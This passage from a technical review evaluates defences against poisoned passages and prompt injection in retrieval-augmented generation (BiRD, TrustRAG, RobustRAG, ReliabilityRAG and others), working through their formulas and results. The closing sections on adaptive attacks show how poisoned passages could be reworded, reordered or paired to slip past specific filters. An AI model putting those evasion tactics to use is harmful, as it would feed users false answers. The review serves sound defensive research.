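Clustering can also discard good passages that happen to be alike. To prevent this, *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes a passage only if two filters both flag it. The cluster filter flags a passage whose embedding lies too close to the centre of its group. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed, but the text and the algorithm agree on this reading.) For the second filter, a language model lists the passage's entities, the relations between them and its main claim, then compares this outline with outlines of ten hand-checked passages from the same dataset.

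According to the formula, the second filter flags a passage whose outline differs too much from those of the checked passages. But the prompt has the model score how misleading the passage is, from 0 to 10. In one example, the reference passage was about a French aircraft that vanished in 1927, and the two candidates were about the song "Can't Help Falling in Love". The model found neither candidate similar to the reference. It gave the accurate one a 2 and the other, which credited Frank Sinatra with a famous recording, an 8 for confidently making a false claim. The outlines can't explain the difference in scores, so the filter is probably closer to checking the passage against the model's memory a second time than to comparing structures.

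After the two filters, the model checks each remaining passage against the question, the other passages and its own knowledge. Si and colleagues compared their method, SeCon-RAG, with TrustRAG. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) of PoisonedRAG, first without a defence, then with TrustRAG and then with SeCon-RAG. They define ASR as the percentage of poisoned queries or documents that lead the model to an incorrect result.

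| Model and poisoning rate | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B, 20% | 58.0 / 14.5 / 4.5 | 48.2 / 13.6 / 10.2 | 45.5 / 11.8 / 9.1 |
| Mistral-12B, 100% | 98.2 / 3.6 / 3.6 | 90.9 / 1.8 / 2.5 | 89.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 30.5 / 6.4 / 5.5 | 31.8 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 16.4 / 6.4 / 3.6 |
| GPT-4o, 100% | 81.8 / 2.7 / 2.4 | 68.2 / 0.1 / 0.0 | 64.1 / 1.8 / 1.8 |

SeCon-RAG and TrustRAG both stop most attacks, and the difference between them is usually small. SeCon-RAG has a clear advantage in only one of these twelve comparisons, HotpotQA with Mistral and 20% poison. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B and 100% poison, it did worse than TrustRAG, at 10.9% against 3.0%.

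Requiring two reasons to remove a passage weakens security, because the combined filter can never remove more poison than either filter alone. Si and colleagues found that without the later consistency check, the ASR on fully poisoned HotpotQA was 56% with Mistral. In Zhou and colleagues' test, TrustRAG's first stage alone left it at 8% with a Mistral model of the same size. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that SeCon-RAG's first stage is much more lenient and depends on the later check to catch what it lets through. Si and colleagues also tested the system with the cluster filter and the later check but without the second filter. On fully poisoned HotpotQA, this gave an ASR of 2% and an accuracy of 81%, slightly better than the full system's 3.6% and 75.7%.

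### Searching again with each passage as the query

*BiRD* (bidirectional ranking defence) looks for the resemblance in search results instead of measuring it between passages directly, and it needs only the retriever. It first retrieves 20 passages with the user's query, which gives the forward ranking. It then uses each passage's text as a new query and retrieves 20 more, which gives that passage's backward ranking. This second search excludes the passage itself, which would otherwise nearly always come first.

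BiRD next compares the two rankings. Let m be the number of passages that appear in both, and let r_f and r_b be a passage's rank in the forward and backward lists. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (r_f − r_b)² / ( m(m² − 1) )

The sum runs over the shared passages. The value is 1 if they come in the same order in both lists and −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and BiRD sets it to 0 if the lists share fewer than two passages. The final score divides the passage's relevance to the query by one minus this correlation:

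S = sim(q, p) / (1 − ρ)

The system removes every passage with S above a threshold, normally 2.5, and gives the rest to the language model. Suppose two passages each share four passages with the forward list, numbered 1 to 4 in forward order.

| | Suspicious passage | Ordinary passage |
|---|---|---|
| Backward order | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| Sum of squared rank differences | 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 |
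| Correlation | 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 | 1 − 60/60 = 0 |
| Relevance | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| S | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 0.7 / 1 = 0.7 |
| Decision | Remove | Keep |

Relevance affects the score, but the correlation determines the outcome in both cases. If the two passages exchanged relevance values, S would be 3.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second, and the decisions would be the same. S exceeds 2.5 when the correlation is greater than 1 − relevance/2.5, which is 0.64 for a relevance of 0.9 and 0.72 for a relevance of 0.7.

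Poisoned passages should have high correlations for two reasons. The first, which *BiRD* emphasises, is that they cluster. In its preliminary tests, the poisoned passages ranked at the top of the forward ranking, and searching with any one of them returned the others at the top again. Searching with a benign passage gave a more even spread. The second reason applies even to a lone poisoned passage. If a passage opens with a copy of the question, its embedding is close to the question's, so searching with either should return similar lists. BiRD may therefore detect imitation of the query as well as imitation among passages. This would explain why it reportedly kept working on HotpotQA as the number of poisoned passages varied from one to five, even though clustering alone can't detect a single one.

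### Where the formula is fragile

S is undefined when the correlation is exactly 1, because the formula then divides by zero. The natural fix is to treat S as infinite and remove the passage, which is reasonable when 15 shared passages come in the same order but not when only two do.

With two shared passages, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. A benign passage whose backward list happens to include two of the forward results in the same order therefore gets the most suspicious score possible. If the order were random, this would happen half the time. For a passage with a relevance of 0.9, the chance of removal would be one in six with three or four shared passages and about 12% with five. The chance is probably higher in practice, since two lists on the same subject are likely to agree to some extent. The correlation also ignores how much the lists overlap, so a passage that shares two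 results out of 20 can score higher than one that shares 18.

Another problem is that *BiRD* defines the ranks as positions in the full lists, which can put the correlation outside its stated range of −1 to 1. Suppose the two shared passages are 1st and 2nd in the forward list but 10th and 20th in the backward list. The squared differences are 81 and 324, a total of 405, so the formula gives 1 − 6 × 405/6, or −404. The result stays within the stated range only if the software first renumbers the shared passages. They are then 1st and 2nd in both lists, and the correlation is 1.

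With a relevance of 0.9, the first reading gives S = 0.9/405, or about 0.002, and keeps the passage, while the second removes it. The stated range suggests that renumbering is the intended reading of BiRD. But the positions in the full lists are also useful, because a poisoned group should be near the top of both. Requiring a minimum overlap before removing any passage could avoid the worst errors.

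The threshold also depends on the scale of the relevance score. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so S can exceed 1 only if the correlation is positive. Dot products have no such limit, and in Su and colleagues' *Chicago Fire* example, the poisoned passage scored 1.406 with Contriever. At that score, a correlation of only 0.44 would be enough for removal. A retriever with much larger scores would need a different threshold.

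### BiRD's results under attack

The main experiments add five poisoned passages per question, retrieve 20 passages and score the responses by string matching. With Qwen2.5-7B as the language model and Contriever as the retriever, BiRD lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 0.89 to 0.16 and raised accuracy from 0.34 to 0.62.

BiRD lowers PoisonedRAG's ASR in every combination tested, but by varying amounts. *BiRD* reports results for 27 combinations of three question sets, three retrievers and three language models. Without a defence, the ASR ranged from 0.75 to 0.95. With BiRD, it ranged from 0.06 (Mistral-7B with the ANCE retriever on Natural Questions) to 0.51 (Llama-3.1-8B with the DPR retriever on HotpotQA).

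BiRD had almost no effect on prompt injection. With Qwen2.5-7B and Contriever on Natural Questions, the ASR went from 0.26 to 0.25. Across the 27 combinations, it fell in ten, rose in twelve and stayed the same in five, never changing by more than 0.07. This is surprising, because passages that carry the same kind of instruction should also resemble one another. Part of the explanation may be that scoring by string matching can find the target answer even without poisoned passages, as in Dahal and Xiong's tests, so much of the 0.26 could be background that no filter would remove.

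*BiRD* nevertheless presents its results on prompt injection as evidence that the threshold carries over from one attack to another. It sets the threshold at 2.5 using the scores of PoisonedRAG passages on MS MARCO, then applies it to prompt injection with Qwen2.5-7B. The attack success rate was 0.27 with Contriever, 0.22 with ANCE and 0.25 with DPR. The paper compares these rates with those of other defences but not with the undefended rate, which was 0.26 with all three retrievers. The threshold did little harm, but these results are not good evidence that it detects an unfamiliar attack.

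### Does BiRD need both signals?

An ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, compared the full score with relevance alone and correlation alone. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B, with ASR first and accuracy second.

| Rule for removing a passage | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance above 0.85 | 0.34 / 0.70 | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.41 / 0.75 |
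| Correlation above 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.62 | 0.44 / 0.70 | 0.42 / 0.71 |
| S above 2.5 | 0.24 / 0.69 | 0.16 / 0.62 | 0.24 / 0.71 |

The combined score stops the most attacks on all three sets, but the three rules are not equally strict. For passages with a relevance above 0.375, the combined rule's correlation cutoff is below 0.85, so it removes everything the second rule would and more. Some of its advantage must come from this. A fairer test would adjust each rule until all three removed the same number of benign passages. In the first row, discarding only the closest matches to the query cut the ASR on HotpotQA from 0.93 to 0.34, which again suggests that these passages can be detected by their imitation of the query.

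*BiRD* also tried two other measures in place of Spearman's correlation, again on HotpotQA. The Jaccard measure, which considers only how many passages the lists share, lowered the ASR to 0.37, compared with 0.24 for Spearman's. Rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the lists, left it at 0.88. The Jaccard result suggests that the amount of overlap is informative too, although the final score ignores it. Rank-biased overlap may have failed because its values are seldom close enough to 1 for S to exceed 2.5, in which case a lower threshold might have helped.

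In tests of thresholds from 1 to 3.5, values between 2 and 3 gave the best balance, with an attack success rate (ASR) below 0.25 and accuracy above 0.6. A lower threshold removes more passages, both poisoned and clean. The method still lowered the ASR when the system retrieved 50 passages, at most five of them poisoned.

### When similarity is a good sign and when it is a bad one

GRADA ranks passages higher when they resemble other retrieved passages, while TrustRAG counts that resemblance against them. Both report large reductions in successful attacks. These results are compatible because GRADA's main experiments plant one poisoned passage per question, and TrustRAG's clustering starts to work only when there are at least two.

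Suppose a pool contains five poisoned passages and five benign ones. The poisoned passages have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, the benign ones have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, and the similarity between the two groups is 0.3. Each poisoned passage then has a total similarity of 4 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3 = 5.1, and each benign one has 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 3.5. A method that picks the five most central passages would fill the context with poisoned ones. GRADA's query penalty would not reliably prevent this. If the poisoned passages had a query similarity of 0.95 and the benign ones 0.60, the usual penalty would cut the links between the two groups but not those within them, and all ten passages would tie. If only one of the ten passages were poisoned, its total would be 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, and it would rank last.

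Which method works therefore depends on how many poisoned passages there are, how similar they are to one another, and how similar they are to the benign ones.

| Poisoned passages | Similarity among them | Similarity to benign ones | Method that rewards similarity | Method that removes tight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | Low | Usually drops it | Misses it |
| One | – | High | Often keeps it | Misses it, or removes benign text with it |
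| Several | High | Low | Promotes them | Removes them |
| Several | High | High | Keeps them | May remove benign text too |
| Several | Low | Low | Usually drops them | Misses them |
| Several | Low | High | Often keeps them | Misses them |

BiRD is a partial exception to the last column, since it may catch a single passage that imitates the query. The two rows with high similarity to benign text and no tight group are the hardest cases because neither method has a reliable signal there. An operator also can't tell which row applies, since checking each of the three facts requires knowing which passages are poisoned.

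### True text that looks like an attack

Accurate passages can be nearly identical. Newspapers often print the same news agency report with few changes, websites copy company press releases, and many sites republish Wikipedia articles. A query about a recent event could easily retrieve five near-identical copies of one accurate report. Their cosine similarity and ROUGE-L scores would both be close to 1, above TrustRAG's thresholds of 0.85 and 0.25, so its first stage would probably discard them all.

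BiRD could make the same mistake. Suppose the five copies take the top five places in the forward ranking, and a search with one of them returns the other four first, in the same order, followed by five more passages from the forward list. Even if those last five were in the reverse of their forward order, the correlation over the nine shared passages would be 1 − 240/720, or 0.67. With a relevance of 0.9, S would be 2.7, and BiRD would remove the report. A tight group at the top of both lists is enough to produce a high correlation, whether or not the group is poisoned.

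Zhou and colleagues' counts of clean passages are the closest available evidence of how often this kind of error occurs. With no poison in the collection, TrustRAG's first stage removed between 12% and 33% of the retrieved passages, depending on the question set and the embedding model. Without the ROUGE-L check, it removed about half. The losses were highest on MS MARCO, perhaps because text is copied between web pages more often than between Wikipedia articles. SeCon-RAG offers some protection because it would remove the report only if its second filter classified the report as misleading.

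A gentler response to a group of very similar passages would be to keep one and discard the rest. An accurate agency report would then remain in the context, and five poisoned passages would lose their advantage in numbers. One poisoned passage would still remain, but rewarding similarity works best when there is only one. Information about the source could also help, since five established newspapers are less likely to have planted the same falsehood than five pages from one new account. However, if the agency's report is wrong, all five newspapers will repeat the error.

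## Checking whether passages support the same answer

GRADA and the clustering defences compare passages by their wording, their embeddings or the search results they lead to. These comparisons don't show whether two passages agree. For example, "The iPhone SE was released in 2015" and "The iPhone SE was released in 2016" contradict each other but differ by only one digit. "Apple began selling the phone in March 2016" supports the second sentence but shares few words with it.

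Embeddings register such differences poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer named a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. Averaged over the models and several ways of writing the numbers, the correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit numbers, the models did no better than chance. This evidence is indirect, because the test left out dates and required the models to judge which number was larger.

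*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity of two numbers' embeddings depended more on how alike the numbers looked than on how close their values were. Negation can be just as hard to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which two nearly identical sentences about grant funding had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one raised it to 0.98.

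A similarity graph would therefore strongly link the 2015 and 2016 passages. To detect the conflict, a system has to identify each passage's answer to the question and compare those answers.

### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed RobustRAG, the earlier of the two main methods. The language model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, given only that passage, and replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. (The operator can also group passages, but the main tests use one at a time.) A poisoned passage can then corrupt only its own answer. RobustRAG has two ways to combine the answers without letting a bad one determine the final answer.

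Keyword aggregation extracts the important words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer adds nothing to its count. The system keeps the keywords whose count is at least

min(α · r, β)

where r is the number of passages that produced an answer. Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3 for short answers. Suppose eight passages produce answers, seven of them containing "2016" and a poisoned one containing "2015". The threshold is 1.6, so "2016" stays and "2015" goes. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages again.

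Decoding aggregation combines the answers from different passages as the model writes, one token at a time. For each passage, RobustRAG computes the probability of every possible next token. It then adds the probabilities across passages and takes the token with the highest total. If that token leads the runner-up by no more than a margin η, the system uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages. Because a probability can't exceed 1, one poisoned passage can change the lead by at most 1. If the benign passages give "2016" a total of 6.0 and "2015" a total of 1.5, one poisoned passage can cut the lead from 4.5 to 3.5, which is not enough to change the answer.

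### What RobustRAG's certificate guarantees

These limits allow Xiang and colleagues to prove how the system will behave under untested attacks. For each test question, they work out every response that an attacker could cause by adding a given number of passages, whatever the passages say and wherever they rank. The attacker may know the question, the language model and every detail of the defence. If all the possible responses are correct, they count the question as certified. If there are too many possibilities to check, they normally count it as a failure.

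With one poisoned passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues certified 26% to 36% of the questions from Natural Questions, depending on the model and the aggregation method. They certified 31% to 38% on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, and 69% to 71% on a multiple-choice version of it, where the system took a majority vote. Each set had 100 questions, with passages from Google Search.

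RobustRAG's accuracy under the attacks tested was much higher than its certified accuracy. With Mistral-7B and keyword aggregation, it answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under both prompt injection and PoisonedRAG, compared with a certified accuracy of 38%. Without a defence, accuracy was 5% under prompt injection and 16% under PoisonedRAG. In every test, RobustRAG gave the attacker's chosen answer to at most 15% of the questions. An ideal attacker would presumably leave accuracy between the certified and observed figures.

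The certificate has several limits:

- It assumes a maximum number of poisoned passages. PoisonedRAG's original test, with five poisoned passages for five places in the context, is far beyond any such limit. When Xiang and colleagues allowed five poisoned passages among ten, certified accuracy fell to zero.
- The procedure needs the correct answer and the unpoisoned search results, so an operator can certify a set of test questions but not a live query.
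- Xiang and colleagues score responses by string matching, so "Either 2015 or 2016" would pass.

The proof for keyword aggregation also requires the threshold to be higher than the number of poisoned passages. With α at 0.2, if only five passages produce an answer and one is poisoned, the threshold is 1 and any word the attacker chooses will pass the filter. The published procedure doesn't check for this, but the software may, since certified accuracy reached zero with five poisoned passages.

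RobustRAG is also a poor fit for multi-hop questions, because it answers from one passage at a time and no single passage gives the whole answer. Xiang and colleagues tested it only on questions that one passage can answer, and they suggest splitting multi-hop questions into simpler parts.

### Keeping the largest group without a contradiction

Reducing a long answer to keywords loses most of its content. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) therefore uses the separate answers only to choose passages, and the model then writes the final answer from the full text of the chosen passages. The paper is aimed mainly at web search.

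In ReliabilityRAG, the model again answers from each passage alone, and the system drops any passage that produces "I don't know". A language-inference model, trained to classify two statements as consistent, contradictory or unrelated, then compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more, the system links the two passages. In GRADA's graph, a link instead indicates support. ReliabilityRAG then looks for the largest set of passages with no links between them (a maximum independent set). If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one whose passages rank higher.

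Suppose the system retrieves five passages for the question about the iPhone SE.

| Rank | Passage | Answer from this passage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisoned | 2015 |
| 2 | Benign | 2016 |
| 3 | Poisoned | 2015 |
| 4 | Benign | 2016 |
| 5 | Benign | 2016 |

Each of the two poisoned passages contradicts each of the three benign ones, which gives six links. The largest set with no links between its passages is {2, 4, 5}, so the system discards passages 1 and 3, and the model receives only passages that give the correct date.

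If passage 5 is also poisoned, the largest set becomes {1, 3, 5}, and the system discards both benign passages. This is worse than having no defence, because the model would otherwise have received the correct date as well. ReliabilityRAG finds the answer with the most support, so it depends on correct passages outnumbering those that agree on a wrong answer. RobustRAG needs a similar majority. Xiang and colleagues argue that without one, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone.

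The rule for ties also matters. If passage 5 were benign but didn't mention the date, there would be two passages on each side. The system would choose {1, 3} over {2, 4} because a poisoned passage ranks first.

Shen and colleagues justify this preference by noting that search engines have spent over two decades learning to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. The argument is reasonable for a search engine that considers a site's reputation, but much weaker for a system that ranks by similarity to the query, because a passage can easily reach the top by copying the question. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank for this reason. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the passages came from Google, but a relevance reranker then reordered them, so the ranks largely measured relevance.

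### What the theorem assumes

If the language-inference model makes no mistakes, fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, and all the benign passages give compatible answers, then the largest set of compatible passages contains every benign passage and no poisoned ones.

The main theorem allows for mistakes. Let M be the number of passages in the pool, b the number of poisoned ones and g = M − b the number of benign ones. The model falsely reports a contradiction between two benign passages with probability at most ε₁, and misses one between a benign and a poisoned passage with probability at most ε₂. The theorem requires

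b ≤ M/5,  ε₁ < μ/g,  ε₂ < ((1−μ)g − 1) / ((1+δ) · e · g)

for some constants μ between 0 and ½ and δ between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. If the mistakes are also independent of one another, the probability that the largest set contains a poisoned passage falls exponentially as the pool grows.

With 16 benign passages and μ = ¼, the model may miss up to about 25% of real contradictions but may report false ones for only 1.6% of benign pairs. The limit on false reports tightens as the pool grows, because a larger pool has many more benign pairs that a mistake could split.

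The least realistic assumption is that the model's mistakes are independent. Suppose nine passages are benign and one is poisoned, and the model reports no false contradictions but misses 20% of real ones. If its mistakes are independent, the poisoned passage can belong to a largest set only if the model misses at least eight of its nine contradictions, which would happen about twice in 100,000 queries. But for ordinary questions, ReliabilityRAG prompts for answers of only a few keywords, so all nine benign answers may be "2016". The model would then compare the same two answers nine times and either catch every contradiction or miss every one, so the chance of failure would be 20%.

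The theorem also assumes that a passage has the same effect alone as it does among others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might write a passage that leads to a harmless answer by itself and a misleading one alongside others. They consider this less practical when the attacker wants a particular final answer.

### The simulation with imperfect detection

Since the theorem concerns large pools, Shen and colleagues simulated pools of 10 and 20 passages. They generated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with a 5% rate of false contradictions and a 20% or 40% rate of missed ones. They counted a failure whenever any of the largest sets contained a poisoned passage, even if another set of the same size did not. They report that failures stayed close to zero with up to about three poisoned passages out of 10 and seven out of 20.

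These error rates are too high to meet the theorem's conditions, so the simulation suggests that the method works under worse conditions than the proof covers. But "close to zero" understates the failure rate at the higher miss rate. With three poisoned passages out of ten, a 40% miss rate and no false contradictions, a direct calculation gives a failure rate of about 6%.

The simulation also treats mistakes as independent and assumes that every benign passage gives a relevant answer. In real search results, far fewer do. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, the correct answer appeared word for word in 31% of their passages for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA. Ten passages for a typical Natural Questions query would include only about three with the answer. Two poisoned passages might still lose to those three, but three poisoned passages could tie with them.

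### Results with ten passages

The main experiments replace either the first or the last of ten passages with a prompt injection. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly, as judged by GPT-4o, with the injection at rank 1 and then at rank 10.

| Language model | No defence | RobustRAG (keywords) | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.0 / 13.6 | 44.4 / 44.0 | 54.8 / 58.0 |
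| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.4 / 9.6 | 50.4 / 52.2 | 57.0 / 59.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.2 / 41.0 | 57.6 / 59.4 | 59.6 / 65.4 |

ReliabilityRAG does best in every cell. It usually does better when the poisoned passage ranks last, as expected from the rule for ties. Its advantage over RobustRAG is larger when the model writes a short biography. With GPT-4o-mini and the injection at rank 10, the judge gave the biographies an average of 79.0 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG, 61.4 with RobustRAG and 9.8 without a defence.

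The benefit can be much smaller when the planted passage makes a false claim instead of giving an instruction. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini still answered 58.6% of Natural Questions correctly with such a passage at rank 1 and 63.6% with it at rank 10. ReliabilityRAG raised these figures to 64.2% and 65.8%. On TriviaQA with the false claim at rank 1, ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG both scored 60.4%.

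To test several poisoned passages at once, Shen and colleagues first replaced every passage that lacked the answer with a paraphrase of one that had it, then attacked the lowest-ranked passages. On RealtimeQA, with Mistral-7B as the language model and four of ten passages poisoned, accuracy was about 52% for ReliabilityRAG and about 26% for RobustRAG. This is a fair test of how the methods cope with more poison when correct passages have a clear majority, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform on ordinary search results, which seldom have such a majority.

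Another experiment introduced errors into the contradiction check by reversing each verdict with a fixed probability. The next table gives accuracy on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B under prompt injection.

| Contradiction check | Poison at rank 1 | Poison at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49% | 12% |
| Intact | 68% | 60% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 64% | 62% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 55% | 51% |

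A verdict reversed half of the time carries no information about contradictions, so the improvement from 12% to 51% must come from other parts of the method, such as removing passages that give no answer and keeping only a small set of the rest. With the poison at rank 10, detecting contradictions accounts for only the last nine points. Shen and colleagues instead see the 51% result as evidence that the method degrades gracefully.

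### Sampling from larger pools

The time needed to find the largest consistent set grows exponentially with the size of the pool, so Shen and colleagues use random samples for pools of 50 or more. In each of 20 rounds, the system draws two passages and has the model answer from that pair. It then looks for contradictions among the 20 answers and keeps the largest consistent set of samples. Each passage's weight in the draw is 0.9 times that of the passage ranked above it. In a pool of 50, the top passage has about 10% of the total weight, the 25th 0.8% and the last 0.06%.

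If poisoned passages have a share η of the weight, a sample of two passages is clean with probability (1 − η)², which is 0.81 for η = 0.1. Shen and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 20 samples will then be clean with a probability of at least 97.9%. But a clean majority is enough only if the language-inference model makes no mistakes. Their theorem for an imperfect model holds only if at most a fifth of the samples contain poison. With that limit, the same formula guarantees only a 0.4% probability of success, although the real probability is higher.

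The weighting protects well against poisoned passages at the bottom of the list but much less well against those at the top. In tests with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, Shen and colleagues recorded how often the final selection included a poisoned passage. The middle column below is calculated from the weights.

| Rank of the poisoned passage | Chance of being drawn at least once | Share of queries in which it was selected |
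|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 61.4% |
| 25 | 27% | 12.3% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.8% |

The system almost never draws a poisoned passage at rank 50, so the consistency check rarely has to filter it out. At rank 1, the poisoned passage gets through in most queries. One likely reason is that it can share a sample with a benign passage, and if the model answers correctly from the pair, the system keeps both. Accuracy was still 55.2%, compared with 38.8% without a defence, because the model also saw benign passages.

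The same weighting helps explain why accuracy on the altered Natural Questions set held up fairly well when Shen and colleagues poisoned 20 of the 50 passages. They poisoned the last 20, which together have less than 4% of the weight. The top four passages together have 35%, and an attacker who controlled them would contaminate more than half of the samples on average.

Shen and colleagues also tried an injection that made the model offer both the correct answer and the attacker's. A language-inference model rarely treats "2015 or 2016" as contradicting "2016". At rank 1, this injection increased selection of the poisoned passage from 61.4% to 72.4% of queries, but accuracy didn't fall because the model usually chose the answer that the benign passages also gave.

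### Using the source as a separate signal

A passage's source can be evidence of its reliability, however the passage is worded. Copying the question into a blog post makes the post more similar to the query without making its source more reliable. Knowing the source could also help when most of the retrieved passages are wrong, since counting how many passages agree fails in that case.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple version. They multiply a passage's similarity to the query by a fixed weight for its type of source:

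score = sim(q, p) × λ(source)

Peer-reviewed research has a weight of 0.95, government sources 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40 and AI-generated text 0.30. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose these weights by judgement. The system retrieves 15 passages and keeps the five with the highest scores.

The test used 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading claims and carried the label "AI-generated" or "user-generated". Over ten queries, the average share of these ten documents in the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 of 50 places to 14. The share fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

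The reduction is surprisingly small, given how heavily the weights penalize low-rated sources. An AI-generated passage with a perfect similarity of 1 would score 0.30, less than a peer-reviewed passage with a similarity of 0.32. The pool may often have contained too few reliable passages to replace the false ones. For the two queries whose results got worse, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the weights lowered the rank of accurate documents from low-rated sources, and false ones replaced them. With only ten queries, the average could easily have been different.

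The test also made the task easy by labelling every false document as a low-rated source. When the researchers gave such documents more reputable labels, the reranker was worse at removing them. A real attacker might not need to forge a label, because an edit to a Wikipedia article or a file added to a company's internal store automatically gets the reputation of that source. An operator would therefore need to know who wrote or last changed a passage, as well as where it is stored.

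Source weights may be more useful combined with a consistency check. Shen and colleagues' sampling method can use any measure of reliability instead of rank. Shen and colleagues suggest citation counts for academic papers and the author's seniority for company documents. This would remove the advantage an attacker gains by copying the query, but a poisoned passage from a trusted source would be drawn more often.

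## Attackers who know the defence, and tests by other researchers

Apart from source weights, every method described so far judges a passage by its text or by what a retriever or language model does with that text. An attacker who knows which feature a defence measures can try to write passages without it. Few published results test this kind of attack, called an adaptive attack. Most groups test their defence against older attacks, chiefly PoisonedRAG, that were not designed to evade it. Tests by other researchers provide another check, though those researchers often have a competing defence to promote.

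### What the attacker has to change

| Signal | Methods that use it | What an informed attacker aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the other passages | GRADA | A passage that resembles the benign ones as well as the query, or a companion for it |
| Tight groups | TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG | A single passage, or several with varied wording |
| Search results in the same order as the query's | BiRD | A passage that leads to a differently ordered list |
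| Agreement among answers | RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG | More passages for the wrong answer than for the right one |

Some of these changes are small. In the earlier example, a suspicious passage led to the first four results in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, so BiRD scored it 4.5 and removed it. If the order were 2, 1, 4, 3, the correlation would drop from 0.8 to 0.6 and the score to 2.25, just under the threshold of 2.5, so BiRD would keep the passage. With more shared results, the attacker would have to reorder more of them.

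Outnumbering the correct passages is harder, but it doesn't constrain the wording. "Apple released the iPhone SE in 2015" and "The first units reached shops that spring, a year before 2016" are worded differently but count as two votes for the same wrong date. Rewording passages to escape clustering therefore doesn't weaken an attack on RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG. GRADA is the only method in the table that might penalise rewording, because it scores a passage higher for having similar neighbours.

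### Adding a near-copy

The four-passage example from the discussion of GRADA had three benign passages, a, b and c, and one poisoned passage, p. HRSIM, the version of GRADA that penalises similarity to the query, cut all of p's links and ranked it last. Suppose the attacker adds a second poisoned passage, p′, which has a similarity of 0.98 to p and is otherwise the same. Both have a query similarity of 0.95, so the link between them has a weight of 0.98 − 0.4 × (0.95 + 0.95) = 0.22. Neither has a link to a benign passage.

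| Passage | HRSIM score with p alone | HRSIM score with p and p′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| c | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| p | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| p′ | – | 0.20 |

A system that keeps three passages would now keep b and both poisoned ones. Plain similarity does no better. D2DSIM ranks the two copies first and second, at 0.204 each, ahead of a at 0.202.

The result follows from how GRADA spreads its scores. Take any group of k passages that have links to one another but none to the rest of the pool, and let S be the group's total score. In each round, every member receives the equal share (1 − d)/M. The members also pass 85% of their scores along their links, and all of it stays in the group. When the scores settle,

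S = k(1 − d)/M + dS, so S = k/M

The damping factor d cancels out, so a closed group's total score depends only on its size. The average score in a closed group of any size is therefore 1/M, the same score that two passages get when they are linked only to each other.

If the benign passages form a closed group, their average score is also 1/M, so the poisoned pair outranks every benign passage that scores below average. In a pool of ten with five places, HRSIM excludes the pair only if at least five of the eight benign passages score above 0.10. This requires a few weakly linked benign passages to score low enough to keep the average at 0.10. The query penalty, which isolates a lone poisoned passage, helps the attacker here by separating the pair from the benign text.

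### Merging copies first

If the system merges p and p′ before it builds the network, the pool has four passages again and the one it keeps scores 0.04. Zheng and colleagues plant only one poisoned passage per question, arguing that a clustering algorithm could find and merge repeated entries. Their experiments assume this merging, but the reranking procedure they describe does not include it. *GuardRAG* (2026) does include it, retrieving more passages than usual, removing near-duplicates, and then looking for suspicious clusters among the rest.

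Merging alone can fail if the attacker varies the wording of the poisoned passages. In the example, HRSIM keeps the link between the two passages as long as their similarity is above 0.76. If the system merges passages only above 0.85, the cosine threshold that TrustRAG uses, a pair with a similarity of 0.80 stays linked but is not merged, so each passage still scores 0.20.

An operator could close this particular gap by raising the penalty α from 0.4 to 0.45, which removes the link between any two such passages whose similarity to each other is below about 0.85 and keeps the benign links. Operators should therefore set the merging threshold and the penalty together. But an attacker can reopen the gap by copying the question less closely. If the pair's query similarity fell to 0.70, still the highest in the pool, the link would survive at any similarity between the two passages above 0.63.

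### Half of the pool, or a tenth of it

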